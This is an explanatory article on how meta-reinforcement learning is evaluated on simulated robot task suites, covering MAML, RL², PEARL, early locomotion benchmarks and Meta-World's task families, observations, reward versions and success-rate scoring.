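# Testing Generalisation in Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Robotic Task Suites

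## What meta-reinforcement learning is and what a test of it must measure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It usually learns one task at a time, and slowly. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) pointed out that an agent learning an Atari game needed tens of thousands of episodes, close to 40 days of continuous play, while a human player needed about two hours. Meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, trains an agent over many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a small amount of experience. To find out whether this works, researchers build suites of simulated robot tasks, train agents on some of them and test on others. In *Meta-World*, Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) built one of the most widely used suites, with fifty table-top tasks for a single robot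 arm.

A test of meta-reinforcement learning depends heavily on what counts as a "new" task. It could be a familiar task with the puck ten centimetres further left, or one the arm has never had to do, such as opening a window.

### A task as a decision process

In one Meta-World task, an agent controls a robot arm that must push a puck across a table to a goal. At each step the agent reads the state, which gives the positions of the gripper and the puck and how far open the gripper is, and picks an action. An action in Meta-World is four numbers between −1 and 1, three to move the gripper and one to set the force of its fingers. The simulator moves the arm and the puck and returns a reward, which rises as the gripper nears the puck and the puck nears the goal, and is 10 when the puck reaches the goal. After a fixed number of steps the episode ends and everything goes back to a starting position.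 The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, here a neural network, and learning means changing the network so that it collects more reward in later episodes.

The formal name for this set-up is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple

$$M = \langle S, A, P, P_0, R, \gamma, T \rangle.$$

$S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. The dynamics $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ give the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property). $P_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $R$ is the reward function, $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, and $T$ is the horizon, or length of an episode. The return of an episode $\tau$ is its discounted sum of rewards, $G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T}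 \gamma^t r_t$. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return in one MDP.

Meta-RL treats each MDP as a single training example. Tasks could differ in any part of the MDP, but in practice designers keep the states and actions the same and vary the reward, the dynamics or the starting states. Yu and colleagues define a Meta-World task by its reward function, the object's initial position and the target position. Here, a task family means one kind of job, such as pushing a puck, across all its object and goal positions, and a task instance means that job with one fixed set of positions.

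### The objective, and which attempts count

Meta-RL has two nested loops of learning. The inner loop works inside one task: it takes the data $D$ that the agent has collected there so far and returns the settings of a policy. The outer loop works across tasks and tunes the parameters $\theta$ of the inner loop, so that the policies it produces get better. The agent meets each task in a trial, a run of $H$ consecutive episodes in the same MDP. Beck and colleagues give the objective as

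$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)} \left[ \mathbb{E}_{D} \left[ \sum_{\tau \in D_{K:H}} G(\tau) \;\middle|\; f_\theta, M \right] \right],$$

where $f_\theta$ is the inner loop and $p(M)$ the task distribution, the collection of tasks with their probabilities. In words: draw a task, let the agent run a trial in it, add up the returns from episode $K$ onwards, and average over tasks.

$K$, which researchers call the shot, is the number of unscored episodes the agent gets before scoring starts. With $K = 0$, every episode is scored, so the agent has to earn reward while it is still finding out what the task is. With a larger $K$, it can explore first. Both conventions are in use. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation by cumulative return over the first $k$ attempts, and also by the score on attempt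 $k+1$ after $k$ unscored episodes.

Whether early attempts count toward the score can reverse a ranking. Suppose that two agents each get three attempts at pushing a puck to a goal they cannot see. The first agent spends its first attempt searching and fails, then succeeds twice. The second never adapts but succeeds 70% of the time on every attempt. If all attempts count, the first agent averages 67% and loses. If the first attempt is free and only the second is scored, the first agent wins by 100% to 70%. The choice also shapes what agents learn, since, as Beck and colleagues note, a free period rewards riskier exploration, which may be fine in a simulator but is less acceptable for a robot in somebody's kitchen.

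A single final score is weak evidence of adaptation, because an agent may do well on a test task either by learning during the task or because its policy already suited it. Distinguishing the two requires the score from each attempt. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, complain that many papers use "performance" for the final test result alone, and they define separate measures. Adaptation speed is the slope of the performance curve over successive rounds of learning in the test task. Sample efficiency is how much the agent improves for a given amount of experience.

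### Three ways to adapt

MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, adapts by gradient steps from a learned starting point. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) begin each task with the same network parameters $\phi_0$. The agent runs some episodes, estimates which change to the parameters would raise its return, and takes a step in that direction: $\phi_1 = \phi_0 + \alpha \nabla \hat{J}(\phi_0)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. It then collects new episodes with $\phi_1$, and the outer loop adjusts $\phi_0$ to raise the return after the step. The starting policy can perform poorly as long as it performs well after a step or two. In Finn and colleagues' experiments with simulated running robots, two or three steps were enough for good performance, though each step used 20 episodes, or 40 in one of the problems. Because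 the policy changes only after a full batch of episodes, MAML suits tests that score the agent after some unscored attempts. Its inner loop is a general-purpose learning algorithm, so under some conditions it can keep improving even in tasks unlike those it trained on.

In RL², adaptation happens in a network's memory. Duan and colleagues use a recurrent network, which carries a set of internal values, the hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward for that action and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The hidden state carries over between episodes within a trial and is reset when a new task begins. At test time the network's weights stay fixed, so whatever the agent learns about the task is stored in the hidden state. The outer loop is ordinary reinforcement learning on the total reward of the trial, so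 early exploration is worthwhile if it leads to more reward later. In a maze with a hidden target, for example, the best strategy is to search in the first episode and head straight for the target in the second. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) developed the same idea in parallel in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. On gambling problems with fifty slot machines and ten pulls, Duan and colleagues' network earned 6.8 on average against 6.5 for the Gittins index, a hand-designed rule, but with 500 pulls it fell behind, 438.9 to 463.7. Such a learned procedure may fit its training tasks closely, and Beck and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to tasks from outside their distribution.

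PEARL (probabilistic embeddings for actor-critic RL), introduced by Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, adapts by inferring a short vector $z$ that describes the task. PEARL trains a second network to estimate $z$ from experience. This network turns each recorded transition (state, action, reward, next state) into a bell curve over possible values of $z$ and multiplies the curves together, so the order of the transitions does not matter and more evidence narrows the estimate. In a new task, the agent draws a $z$ at random from its prior, acts on it for a whole episode, updates the estimate and draws again. Rakelly and colleagues scored the agent after two such episodes. PEARL can reuse old data for most of its training, so it needed 20 to 100 times fewer training samples than earlier methods on six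 problems with simulated walking and running robots.

Researchers still usually compare new methods with these three. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) compares its new memory-based agent with them and with more recent agents built on transformers, the architecture behind large language models.

### Finding out the task and being told it

Multi-task reinforcement learning also trains one agent on many tasks, but the agent is given the task's identity, which removes the problem that MAML, RL² and PEARL were designed to solve. The policy has the form $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, where $z$ is a label for the task, typically a vector with a one in the task's position and zeros elsewhere. In the revised suite released with *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), the multi-task agent can also see where the goal is. Researchers score the agent on the tasks it trained on, with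 no separate test set.

A high multi-task score therefore shows that one network can hold many skills at once, which is difficult, but it doesn't measure performance on unseen tasks. If the label has one slot per task, a new task would activate a slot that was always zero in training, and the network would have no basis for acting on it. A meta-RL agent gets no label and must work out the task from what happens when it acts. Beck and colleagues treat the task's identity as a hidden part of the state and the rewards as evidence about it. This is why the RL² network takes reward as an input, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses reward only to train the policy.

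A meta-RL test can therefore fail unnoticed. If the observations reveal the task, an agent can do well without adapting, and the test becomes a multi-task test on new tasks. Finn and colleagues deliberately gave an "oracle" policy the goal as an input and used its return as an upper bound on what adaptation could achieve.

### Two kinds of difference between tasks

Yu and colleagues distinguish parametric from non-parametric variation between tasks. Variation is parametric when a few continuous numbers describe every difference between tasks, as the puck's coordinates do for different versions of "reach puck". The variation between "reach puck" and "open window" is non-parametric because the objects differ, they move differently, and success means something else, so no such numbers can describe the difference. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Based on Self-Supervised Task Representation Learning*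 (2023) applies the same distinction to a simulated running robot. Different target speeds are parametric variation, while running at a set speed and running to a goal are separate task families.

With parametric variation, a test task usually lies between tasks the agent has trained on. An agent that has pushed pucks to fifty places on a table can do fairly well at a fifty-first by interpolating. It can't interpolate from pushing pucks to opening a window, so any skill that transfers must be more abstract, such as how to bring the gripper up to an object and apply force to it.

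The distinction also affects what "drawn from the same distribution" can mean. Yu and colleagues define the meta-RL problem with training and test tasks drawn from one distribution, while McLean and colleagues use one distribution for training and another for testing. Najar and colleagues call the held-out families out-of-distribution. For positions, the designer picks a range and samples from it, so the average over held-out samples estimates performance over the whole range. People wrote the fifty families by hand, so there is no range to sample from, and whether opening a window belongs to the same distribution as pushing a puck depends on how the distribution is described. A score on five held-out families is therefore best read as a result about those five.

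### Three claims that a score might support

The weakest claim is that the agent can handle new positions in a task family it knows. A stronger claim is that it can handle a new family close to the known ones, such as reaching a target when a wall is in the way. The strongest is that it can learn an entirely new kind of task. Even very good results for a weaker claim are not evidence for a stronger one.

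Nicholas, Kuhlmann and Kowadlo (2024), in *Graceful task adaptation with a bi-hemispheric RL agent*, sorted Meta-World tasks into tiers along these lines. They trained an RL² network on three task families, froze it, and combined it with a new network that then learned each of nine test tasks. Over the first million steps, the combined agent earned more reward than an agent trained from scratch on reaching and pushing at new positions, including when a wall stood in the way. On the third tier, which included opening a faucet, the agent trained from scratch generally did better. The advantage disappeared roughly where one would expect, although the experiment is small, a million steps is far more than a few attempts, and the researchers suspect that their two-network design hindered the agent on the hardest tasks.

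Comparing tiers like these requires a common measure, and reward is a poor one. Hoppmann and Scholz argue that even rescaled rewards are not comparable between tasks whose reward functions encode different aims. Meta-World instead uses the success rate, which is the share of scored episodes that meet a task's success condition. Typically, the object must end up within a small distance of its goal, such as 5 cm.

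By that measure, even current agents can support the first claim without supporting the second. Grigsby and colleagues' agent is near perfect on six tests that each vary the positions within a single family, but it fails to generalise to Meta-World's five held-out families. Najar and colleagues report success above 50% on held-out families, so failure there is not inevitable. Their result supports the second claim at most, because Yu and colleagues deliberately chose training tasks that resemble the test tasks in structure, and every test uses the same arm at the same table.

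## What the earlier, narrower benchmarks could and could not show

Before Meta-World, the usual tests of meta-RL on simulated robots took one skill and varied its target. The agent had to run at a certain speed, run in a certain direction or reach a certain point, without being told the target. Good scores were evidence that an agent could quickly work out a hidden fact about its task, but almost no evidence that it could learn a new kind of task.

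### The standard tests

Finn and colleagues built several of these tests for MAML. In the simplest, 2D navigation, a point must move to a goal somewhere in a unit square. The agent sees only the point's position, and its reward at each step is minus the squared distance to the goal. The harder tests use two robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine, a "cheetah" that runs forwards or backwards in a plane and a four-legged "ant". In the speed tests, the reward is minus the gap between the robot's speed and the target speed. In the direction tests, the reward is the robot's speed in the required direction.

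Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL on six problems, some from Finn and colleagues and some from later work by Rothfuss and colleagues. In one, a two-legged walker must move forward, and its physical constants change from task to task. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Based on Self-Supervised Task Representation Learning* and *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (Yuan and Lu, 2022) later reused these tests and gave the ranges.

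| Test | Method | What varies | Range | Training / test tasks | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | MAML | goal position | unit square | fresh draws | 100 |
| Cheetah speed | MAML | target speed | 0 to 2 | fresh draws | 200 |
| Ant speed | MAML | target speed | 0 to 3 | fresh draws | 200 |
| Cheetah and ant direction | both | direction | forward or backward | 2 tasks in all | 200 |
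| Cheetah speed | PEARL | target speed | 0 to 3 | 100 / 30 | 200 |
| Ant goal | PEARL | goal position | up to 3 from the start, any angle | 100 / 30 | 200 |
| Humanoid direction | PEARL | heading | 0° to 360° | 100 / 30 | 200 |
| Walker dynamics | PEARL | mass, friction and similar constants | about 0.3 to 3.4 times the default | 40 / 10 | 200 |

"Fresh draws" means there is no fixed list of tasks. On the running tests, MAML's training drew 40 new targets for each update (20 for navigation) and ran for up to 500 updates, so an agent could train on 20,000 targets. Its test tasks were more draws from the same range. PEARL's training used a fixed list of targets and held out others for testing. The forward-or-backward tests have no tasks to hold out, because the agent practises both directions in training. They only measure whether it can tell which direction is being rewarded.

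Unlike the other tests, the walker test keeps the reward rule the same in every task and changes the agent's body, so the agent has to learn about its body from how it moves. In Yuan and Lu's version, the simulator multiplies each of 32 constants by $1.5^u$, with $u$ drawn between −3 and 3. But if one cautious gait suits most bodies, an agent can score well without adapting.

Rakelly and colleagues also made navigation harder by using sparse rewards at test time, meaning that the agent earned nothing until it came within a set distance of the goal, 0.2 in the harder version. They placed 100 training goals and 100 test goals on the edge of a semicircle. Training on sparse rewards alone would have been extremely difficult, so they trained the agent with dense rewards, which guide it at every step.

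### The target-speed test, step by step

In the cheetah speed test, a single number, the target speed $v^*$, separates one task from another. The reward at each step is

$$r_t = -|v_t - v^*|,$$

where $v_t$ is the robot's current speed. (Later versions also subtract a small penalty for large actions, which the agent can add back because it knows what it did.)

Suppose the cheetah is running at 1.0 and gets a reward of −0.6. The target must be either 0.4 or 1.6. The cheetah then speeds up to 1.1. If the reward rises to −0.5, the target is 1.6, and if it falls to −0.7, the target is 0.4. Two of the 200 rewards in an episode are therefore enough to identify the task. If the cheetah is standing still, one reward is enough, because no target is negative.

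Trained agents behave roughly like this. In *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017), Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues tested two agents that adapt through memory, one of them similar to RL², on Finn and colleagues' running tests. Both agents identified the task in the first steps of the first episode and ran well from then on. The reward is an important clue to the task. In *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models* (2026), Qian, Zhang and colleagues removed the previous reward from their agent's observations, and its results on the cheetah speed test became clearly worse.

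Once the agent knows the target speed, the task is an ordinary control problem. A policy $\pi(a \mid s, v^*)$ that takes the target speed as an input can solve every task in the range, and Finn and colleagues' oracle was such a policy. A meta-RL agent needs the same policy plus an estimate of $v^*$, which is a single number.

The test speeds are also very close to the training speeds. If 100 training speeds are spread at random between 0 and 3, a new speed is on average only about 0.015 from the nearest one. The agent has already learned to run at almost exactly that speed, with the same legs and on the same ground. Success on a held-out speed therefore shows that the agent can interpolate within one skill and has not merely memorised 100 separate speeds, but no test task requires a movement the agent did not learn in training.

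### What the early results established

On the forward-or-backward cheetah test, Finn and colleagues report that MAML's average return was −51 before any adaptation, 293 after one gradient step and 316 after three. MAML had found a starting point from which a single update could reverse the robot's running direction. This was striking at the time, because in the same experiments an agent pretrained on all the tasks and then fine-tuned sometimes did worse than one that started from random weights.

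That single update used 20 episodes of 200 steps, or 4,000 steps, to settle a question with two possible answers. Mishra and colleagues found that their memory-based agents needed only two episodes and that further episodes didn't help. They wrote that the distribution of running tasks was "quite narrow" and that the best strategy was closer to identifying the task than to a true reinforcement learning algorithm, so they did not treat the result as proof of a better general learner. MAML applies a general method, gradient descent, to tasks that don't need one. The memory-based agents did better by specialising, so their advantage on this test is weak evidence of how they would perform on a different kind of task.

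The other solid result was data efficiency. PEARL needed far fewer training samples than earlier methods, and its final returns were 50 to 100% higher on five of the six problems. On sparse navigation it trained on about a million steps, against about 100 million for MAESN, an earlier method that also represents the task with random variables. At test time PEARL began to adapt after five episodes on average. These gains matter to anyone paying for training, whatever the tasks are. The rankings of the methods are less certain. Rakelly and colleagues found that RL² did much better than earlier papers had reported, possibly because they trained it with a newer algorithm and chose better settings. Tuning probably explains some of the differences between methods in this period.

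### Why narrow training may not lead to new behaviour

Yu and colleagues designed Meta-World to address a weakness they saw in these tests. Meta-RL speeds up learning by exploiting whatever the training tasks have in common. If the tasks all involve one skill with different targets, the best an agent can do is master that skill and identify the target quickly. Training doesn't reward it for investigating an unfamiliar object or putting together a new movement. For example, they argue that an agent trained on a narrow set of tasks without doors is unlikely to learn quickly to open one. The variation that made up the whole task distribution in earlier tests is only the variation within each of Meta-World's fifty task families. The suite keeps a test of the older kind as its easiest level, ML1.

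This seems right as an argument about evidence. If an agent can get a near-perfect score by estimating one number, the score isn't evidence that it can do anything more. Yu and colleagues also claim that policies trained on such narrow distributions "cannot possibly generalize" to learning entirely new tasks faster, which is a stronger claim and harder to establish. MAML may eventually be able to learn an unfamiliar task, but that doesn't mean it learns the task faster. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Beck and colleagues, warns that when test tasks differ enough from training tasks, meta-training can leave an agent worse off than starting from scratch. The objection therefore mostly holds in practice.

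Yu and colleagues argue that broad training is necessary for new behaviour, but their argument doesn't show that it is sufficient. An agent could train on dozens of task families and still learn each of them separately.

### The case for narrow tests

Narrow tests are still useful, partly because they take little compute. Qian and colleagues trained five methods on the cheetah speed test, and each took about 11 to 24 hours on a single graphics card, so a researcher can find out in a day whether a new idea works at all.

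The best possible score is also easier to find on the narrower benchmarks. In the running tests, researchers can estimate it by running a policy that already knows the target. In smaller problems, they can calculate it. Mishra and colleagues generated random decision processes with ten states and five actions, and calculated the best return possible with full knowledge of each process. Their agent achieved 77% of that return with ten episodes. With a hundred episodes it achieved 94%, and the best hand-designed method achieved 95%. Nobody can do this calculation for fifty manipulation tasks, so researchers cannot tell from a 40% success rate there how much better any agent could have done.

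A narrow test can also isolate one ability. Mishra and colleagues put agents in a random maze for two episodes with the goal in the same place, so a faster second episode was good evidence of memory. Their agent took an average of 50 steps to find the goal in the first episode and 35 in the second, while an agent that moved at random took 189 and 188. In mazes larger than those it had trained on, their agent's average fell from 141 steps to 106. Rakelly and colleagues similarly used navigation with sparse rewards to study exploration. When they replaced PEARL's range of guesses about the task with a single best guess, the agent could no longer search effectively and failed to solve the problem. This fault might never have shown up on a test with dense rewards.

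In a narrow benchmark, the reason an agent fails is often visible. *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained agents with MAML on 2D navigation, each with its training goals in a different region, and tested every agent on a grid of goals that extended well beyond the standard training square. Colouring each goal by the reward earned shows where each agent works and where it doesn't. Training in the standard square gave reasonable results across the grid, but moving the training region even slightly ruined them. By contrast, if an agent fails to open a window in Meta-World, it may have explored badly, misread the task, forgotten what it found or lacked the motor skill, and the score alone doesn't show which.

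The simplest tests can be too simple to reveal differences between methods. Finn and colleagues compared MAML with a variant that adapts only a few extra inputs to the network. On 2D navigation, both had returns of about −3.2 after three gradient steps. On the forward-or-backward cheetah task, MAML's return was 316 and the variant's was −43.

### What these tests are for in 2026

Narrow tests are still in use. In October 2026, Najar and colleagues ran the cheetah speed test with targets from 0 to 2 and episodes of 100 steps, and limited the training budget to see which methods adapt efficiently with little data. They used Meta-World to test new task families. They also ran a sparse maze test with 100 training tasks and 24 test tasks, which showed that one rival agent, which often failed, covered exactly the same ground in episode after episode. A success rate alone would not have revealed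 this repetition.

The other current use of these benchmarks is to study what happens when test tasks fall outside the training range. Because one number describes each task, researchers can choose exactly how far outside to go. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) divides cheetah speeds from −3 to 3 into six bands and pairs each training band with each test band, giving 36 combinations. *Adaptive Policy Backbone via Shared Network* (2025) uses a harsher split, training the cheetah on speeds from 0 to 3 and testing it at −2, which means running backwards.

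The tutorial by Beck and colleagues uses a navigation example to explain why such a shift can help or hurt. An agent that has trained on goals along a semicircle learns to search by moving along the arc. If the new goals lie on a larger semicircle, this habit is no longer ideal but is probably still better than starting from nothing. If they lie on the opposite side, the agent searches where the goal can't be, and what it learned in training slows it down.

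Qian and colleagues measured the effect for the cheetah, counting target speeds from 0.5 to 2.5 as inside the range and all others as outside it. Their agent's average return fell from −53 inside the range to −107 outside. The average return of Yuan and Lu's agent fell from −76 to −214. Outside the range, Yuan and Lu's agent did only a little better than a cheetah that ignored the target and always ran at 1.5. Such a cheetah would miss the outside targets by 1.25 on average, for a return of about −250 over 200 steps, before any penalty for large actions.

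The ant did badly even when the test directions lay within the training range. Qian and colleagues set aside a 90-degree wedge of directions for testing and trained on directions on both sides of it. Their agent's return fell from 269 to 59, and Yuan and Lu's fell from 136 to −40. So a high score on held-out targets depends on how densely the training targets surround them, and an agent that scores well may still fail at the same skill in a direction it hasn't practised.

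## Choosing tasks that differ but share structure

The tasks in the narrow tests are too alike to require new behaviour, but tasks can also be too different. Yu and colleagues give Atari games as an example. In one game the agent moves a paddle and in another it shoots at aliens, so skill at the first helps little with the second. Every agent would then do badly on a held-out game, however good its method of adapting, and good and bad methods would get similar scores.

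Meta-World falls between the two extremes. Its tasks use the same robot, table and basic movements but differ in the object and what the robot must do with it.

### Fifty tasks from a few movements

Nearly every Meta-World task begins with the gripper moving towards an object, but what follows varies. McLean and colleagues describe some tasks as applying force to an object (closing a door), some as grasping and moving it (placing a nut on a peg), and some as combining the two (opening a drawer). The table sorts all fifty tasks roughly by what the arm has to do. The task names come from EnvPool's *MetaWorld*, the documentation for a fast reimplementation of the suite.

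| What the arm does | Tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Moves only its hand | reach, reach with a wall, insert hand | 3 |
| Pushes or slides a loose object | push, push with a wall, push back, soccer, sweep, sweep into, coffee push, coffee pull, plate slide (four versions) | 12 |
| Grasps and moves a loose object | pick-place, pick-place with a wall, pick out of hole, bin picking, shelf place, basketball, box close, assembly, disassemble, peg insert, peg unplug | 11 |
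| Uses a tool | hammer, stick push, stick pull | 3 |
| Turns a part | door open, close, lock and unlock; faucet open and close; dial turn; lever pull | 8 |
| Presses or pulls a handle | handle press and handle pull, each from the front and the side | 4 |
| Slides a part or presses a button | drawer open and close, window open and close, button press (four versions), coffee button | 9 |

Twenty-one of the tasks involve a part on a joint, which can only move in a certain way, so the motion the agent must make depends on the joint. *Task Descriptions*, from the Farama Foundation, which maintains Meta-World, lists one task where the agent must turn a dial by 180 degrees and another where it must pull a lever down by 90. A puck isn't on a joint, so it can slide in any direction.

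He, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* that pressing a button and closing a drawer need almost the same policy, because in both the arm moves to a certain point and then pushes. Opening a door and opening a drawer both start with gripping a handle, but then the door swings and the drawer slides. An agent that has learned to open doors and close drawers has therefore practised gripping a handle and moving a drawer along its rails. To open a drawer, it must combine these skills and pull instead of push.

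He et al. also tested whether skills learned for one task could help with another. Their method trains a policy for each task, plus a "guide" that chooses every few steps which task's policy controls the arm. For example, while the agent is learning to open a drawer, the guide can switch to the door-opening policy if that policy is better at grasping handles. The agent then learns from the resulting data. When the researchers added the guide to several existing multi-task methods, the agents needed less data and reached better scores. This is fairly direct evidence that behaviour from one task is useful in another. However, the agents trained on all the tasks involved, so the result doesn't show that they could transfer the behaviour to a task they had never practised.

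The fifty tasks are somewhat less varied than their number suggests. Five are other tasks in the suite with a wall added. Plate slide comes in four versions that differ mainly in direction, and several more tasks are opposites, such as opening and closing a window. These near-duplicates make it easier for an agent to find shared structure, but they also mean that an unseen task can be very close to one the agent knows. How much a score on an unseen task shows about generalisation therefore depends on how similar the task is to the closest one in the training set.

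### One arm and one set of numbers

Every task uses a simulated Sawyer, a single robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. According to EnvPool, each action lasts five steps of the physics simulation, and an episode has at most 500 actions. The agent's four-number action moves the hand rather than the individual joints, so the agent never has to work out how to bend the arm. None of the four numbers turns the wrist, so the agent has to turn a dial or a faucet by pushing on it, which makes these tasks more like ordinary pushing than they would be for a person.

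At each step the agent receives 39 numbers. McLean and colleagues list them by position, counting from zero.

| Positions | Content |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | x, y and z coordinates of the gripper |
| 3 | how far open the gripper is |
| 4–6 | x, y and z coordinates of the first object |
| 7–10 | orientation of the first object, as a quaternion (four numbers that describe a rotation) |
| 11–13 | x, y and z coordinates of the second object |
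| 14–17 | orientation of the second object, as a quaternion |
| 18–35 | the same 18 numbers from the previous step |
| 36–38 | x, y and z coordinates of the goal |

If a task has only one object, the numbers for the second object are zeros. In meta-RL the goal's coordinates are also zeros, so that the agent has to find the goal. A single set of positions doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so the agent needs the numbers from the previous step to tell a sliding puck from a stationary one.

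A neural network normally needs inputs and outputs of a fixed size, so a shared format allows one policy to run on all fifty tasks. McLean and colleagues say that many other robot suites are poorly suited to multi-task and meta-RL because their states and actions differ between tasks. But a shared format isn't enough for transfer. Atari games also have one, because they all use a screen and a joystick. In Meta-World, the numbers also keep much of their meaning across tasks. Positions 4–6 hold the location of the puck in a pushing task and of the handle in a drawer task, so "move the gripper to the point in positions 4–6" is a sensible first step in both.

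The simulator gives the agent exact positions, which a real robot would have to estimate from a camera image, so the suite is easier than real robot work in this respect. A high score therefore does not show whether the agent could recognise an unfamiliar object by sight.

### From one adapted reward to fifty new ones

Meta-World uses dense rewards because an agent rewarded only for completing a task might never complete it. The original suite came with a set of reward functions called V1. A second set, V2, later overwrote it, and many researchers did not say which set they had used. The current release offers both, and the Farama Foundation's *Reward Functions* explains how to select them.

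The designers based the V1 rewards on the reward for a single task, picking up an object and placing it on the far side of a wall. As McLean and colleagues describe it, the gripper moves above the object and opens, goes down, and closes when it is near enough. It then rises high enough to clear any wall, moves above the goal and comes down. For other tasks, the designers removed the steps that weren't needed. For reaching, for instance, they kept only the part that rewards moving towards the goal.

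This saved work but caused several problems. Reward sizes varied widely between tasks, and on pick-place the reward at a single step ranged from slightly below zero to around 1,200. The reward also depended on whether the gripper had already closed on the object at an earlier step, so the agent could be in the same position twice and receive different rewards. For some tasks, an agent that maximised the reward would never reach a high success rate, so failure on those tasks is no evidence against the agent's ability to learn.

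For V2, the designers wrote fifty mostly separate reward functions. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had to be able to learn each task within 20 million steps, and the rewards had to be of similar size across tasks. The rewards were also meant to depend only on the current state and to avoid dictating particular movements, such as lifting the hand as if over a wall when there is no wall.

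Each V2 reward consists of one or more "fuzzy" constraints. An ordinary constraint is either met or not, but a fuzzy one has a value between 0 and 1 that rises as the agent gets closer to meeting it. One constraint might measure how well the gripper holds an object, and another how close the object is to its goal. When both are needed, the reward usually combines their values $a$ and $b$ with the Hamacher product,

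$$H(a,b) = \frac{ab}{a+b-ab}.$$

If the grip is perfect ($a = 1$) but the object is far from the goal ($b = 0.1$), the product is 0.1. A simple average would be 0.55, so the agent could get more than half of the maximum reward just by holding the object. Once a constraint is fully met, it stops affecting the product, so the agent has no reason to keep improving its grip and can start moving the object. The designers then multiplied the result by 10, because PPO learned better with a maximum of 10 than 1.

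### The reach reward at three distances

Reaching has the simplest V2 reward because it has only one constraint, the distance $d$ between the gripper and the goal. Within 5 cm of the goal the reward is 10. Further away, with distances in metres, it is

$$r = \frac{10}{1 + \left(3\,\dfrac{d - 0.05}{m}\right)^2},$$

where $m$, the margin, is the distance from the gripper's starting position to the goal. Suppose the gripper starts 25 cm away, so $m = 0.25$.

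| Distance to goal | $(d - 0.05)/m$ | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 15 cm | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| 5 cm | 0 | 10 |

The curve in this formula differs from the one in the 2021 update of the Meta-World paper, which appears to contain an error. Meta-World took its function for fuzzy constraints from DeepMind's dm_control library. ManiSkill, another robot suite, includes an adapted copy in *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common*, with comments explaining how the function should behave. The output must stay between 0 and 1, and it must equal a set value, 0.1 by default, when the distance outside the target zone equals the margin. The curve printed in 2021 does not meet these conditions. The 3 in the formula comes from dm_control's "long tail" curve, $1/(1 + (kx)^2)$, which equals 0.1 at $x = 1$ only if $k = 3$.

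The reach reward also reveals a lot about a hidden goal. On the first step, $d$ and $m$ are nearly the same, so an agent that has learned the shape of the curve can work out its distance from the goal, and each later reward gives another distance. Four distances, measured from points that don't all lie in one plane, are enough to fix the goal's position. In principle, reaching for a hidden goal is therefore much like running at a hidden target speed. The agent has to find three numbers instead of one, but it can do so within a few steps if it moves in the right directions. Opening an unfamiliar window is harder because no such formula would show the agent how the window moves.

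### Why the score is success and not reward

Meta-World scores agents by whether they complete the task. Most of the success conditions have the form

$$\|o - g\|_2 < \varepsilon,$$

where $o$ is the position of the object (or of the gripper, in reaching), $g$ is the goal and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold. The thresholds differ between tasks. In the current code, the gripper must come within 5 cm of the goal for a reach to succeed, and in pick-place the object must come within 7 cm. Opening a drawer requires the handle to be within 3 cm of its target position. For opening a door the limit is 8 cm, and for pressing a button from the front it is 2 cm.

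A reward total can rank an agent that fails above one that succeeds. In the reach task above, the goal is 25 cm from the start and the episode lasts 500 steps. One agent goes almost straight to a point 8 cm from the goal and stays there. It earns about 8.9 per step, or roughly 4,400 out of a possible 5,000, but never succeeds. Another agent waits at the start for 300 steps, then reaches the goal and stays there. It completes the task but earns only about 2,400.

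Adding up rewards across tasks would be even more misleading, particularly with V1. A small improvement on pick-place, where the reward peaks at 1,200, could outweigh complete success on a task with smaller rewards. The success rate avoids this problem by counting every task equally.

Scoring each episode only as a success or failure loses some information. An agent that opens a drawer almost all the way gets the same zero as one that never touches it, although the first has learned more. The test is also fairly lenient about timing. According to *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025), the original Meta-World counts a success if the object is close enough to the goal at any point in the episode, while some other work requires it to be there at the end. Under Meta-World's rule, a puck that slides through the goal and off the other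 side of the table would count as a success.

### How the reward version changed the results

Agents learn from reward even though the score doesn't include it, so the choice between the V1 and V2 rewards can affect the success rate. McLean and colleagues trained MAML and RL² with each set of rewards, ten times per condition, on ML10 and ML45, the versions of Meta-World with 10 and 45 training families. MAML's success rate on the held-out tasks was statistically the same with either set. RL² did about as well as MAML with V2 but much worse with V1.

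This is probably because RL² takes the reward as an input, while MAML's network does not. The positions in RL²'s observations are in metres, so most are smaller than 1, but the V1 reward on pick-place can be more than a thousand. A network has trouble learning from inputs of such different sizes, and McLean and colleagues did not rescale the reward.

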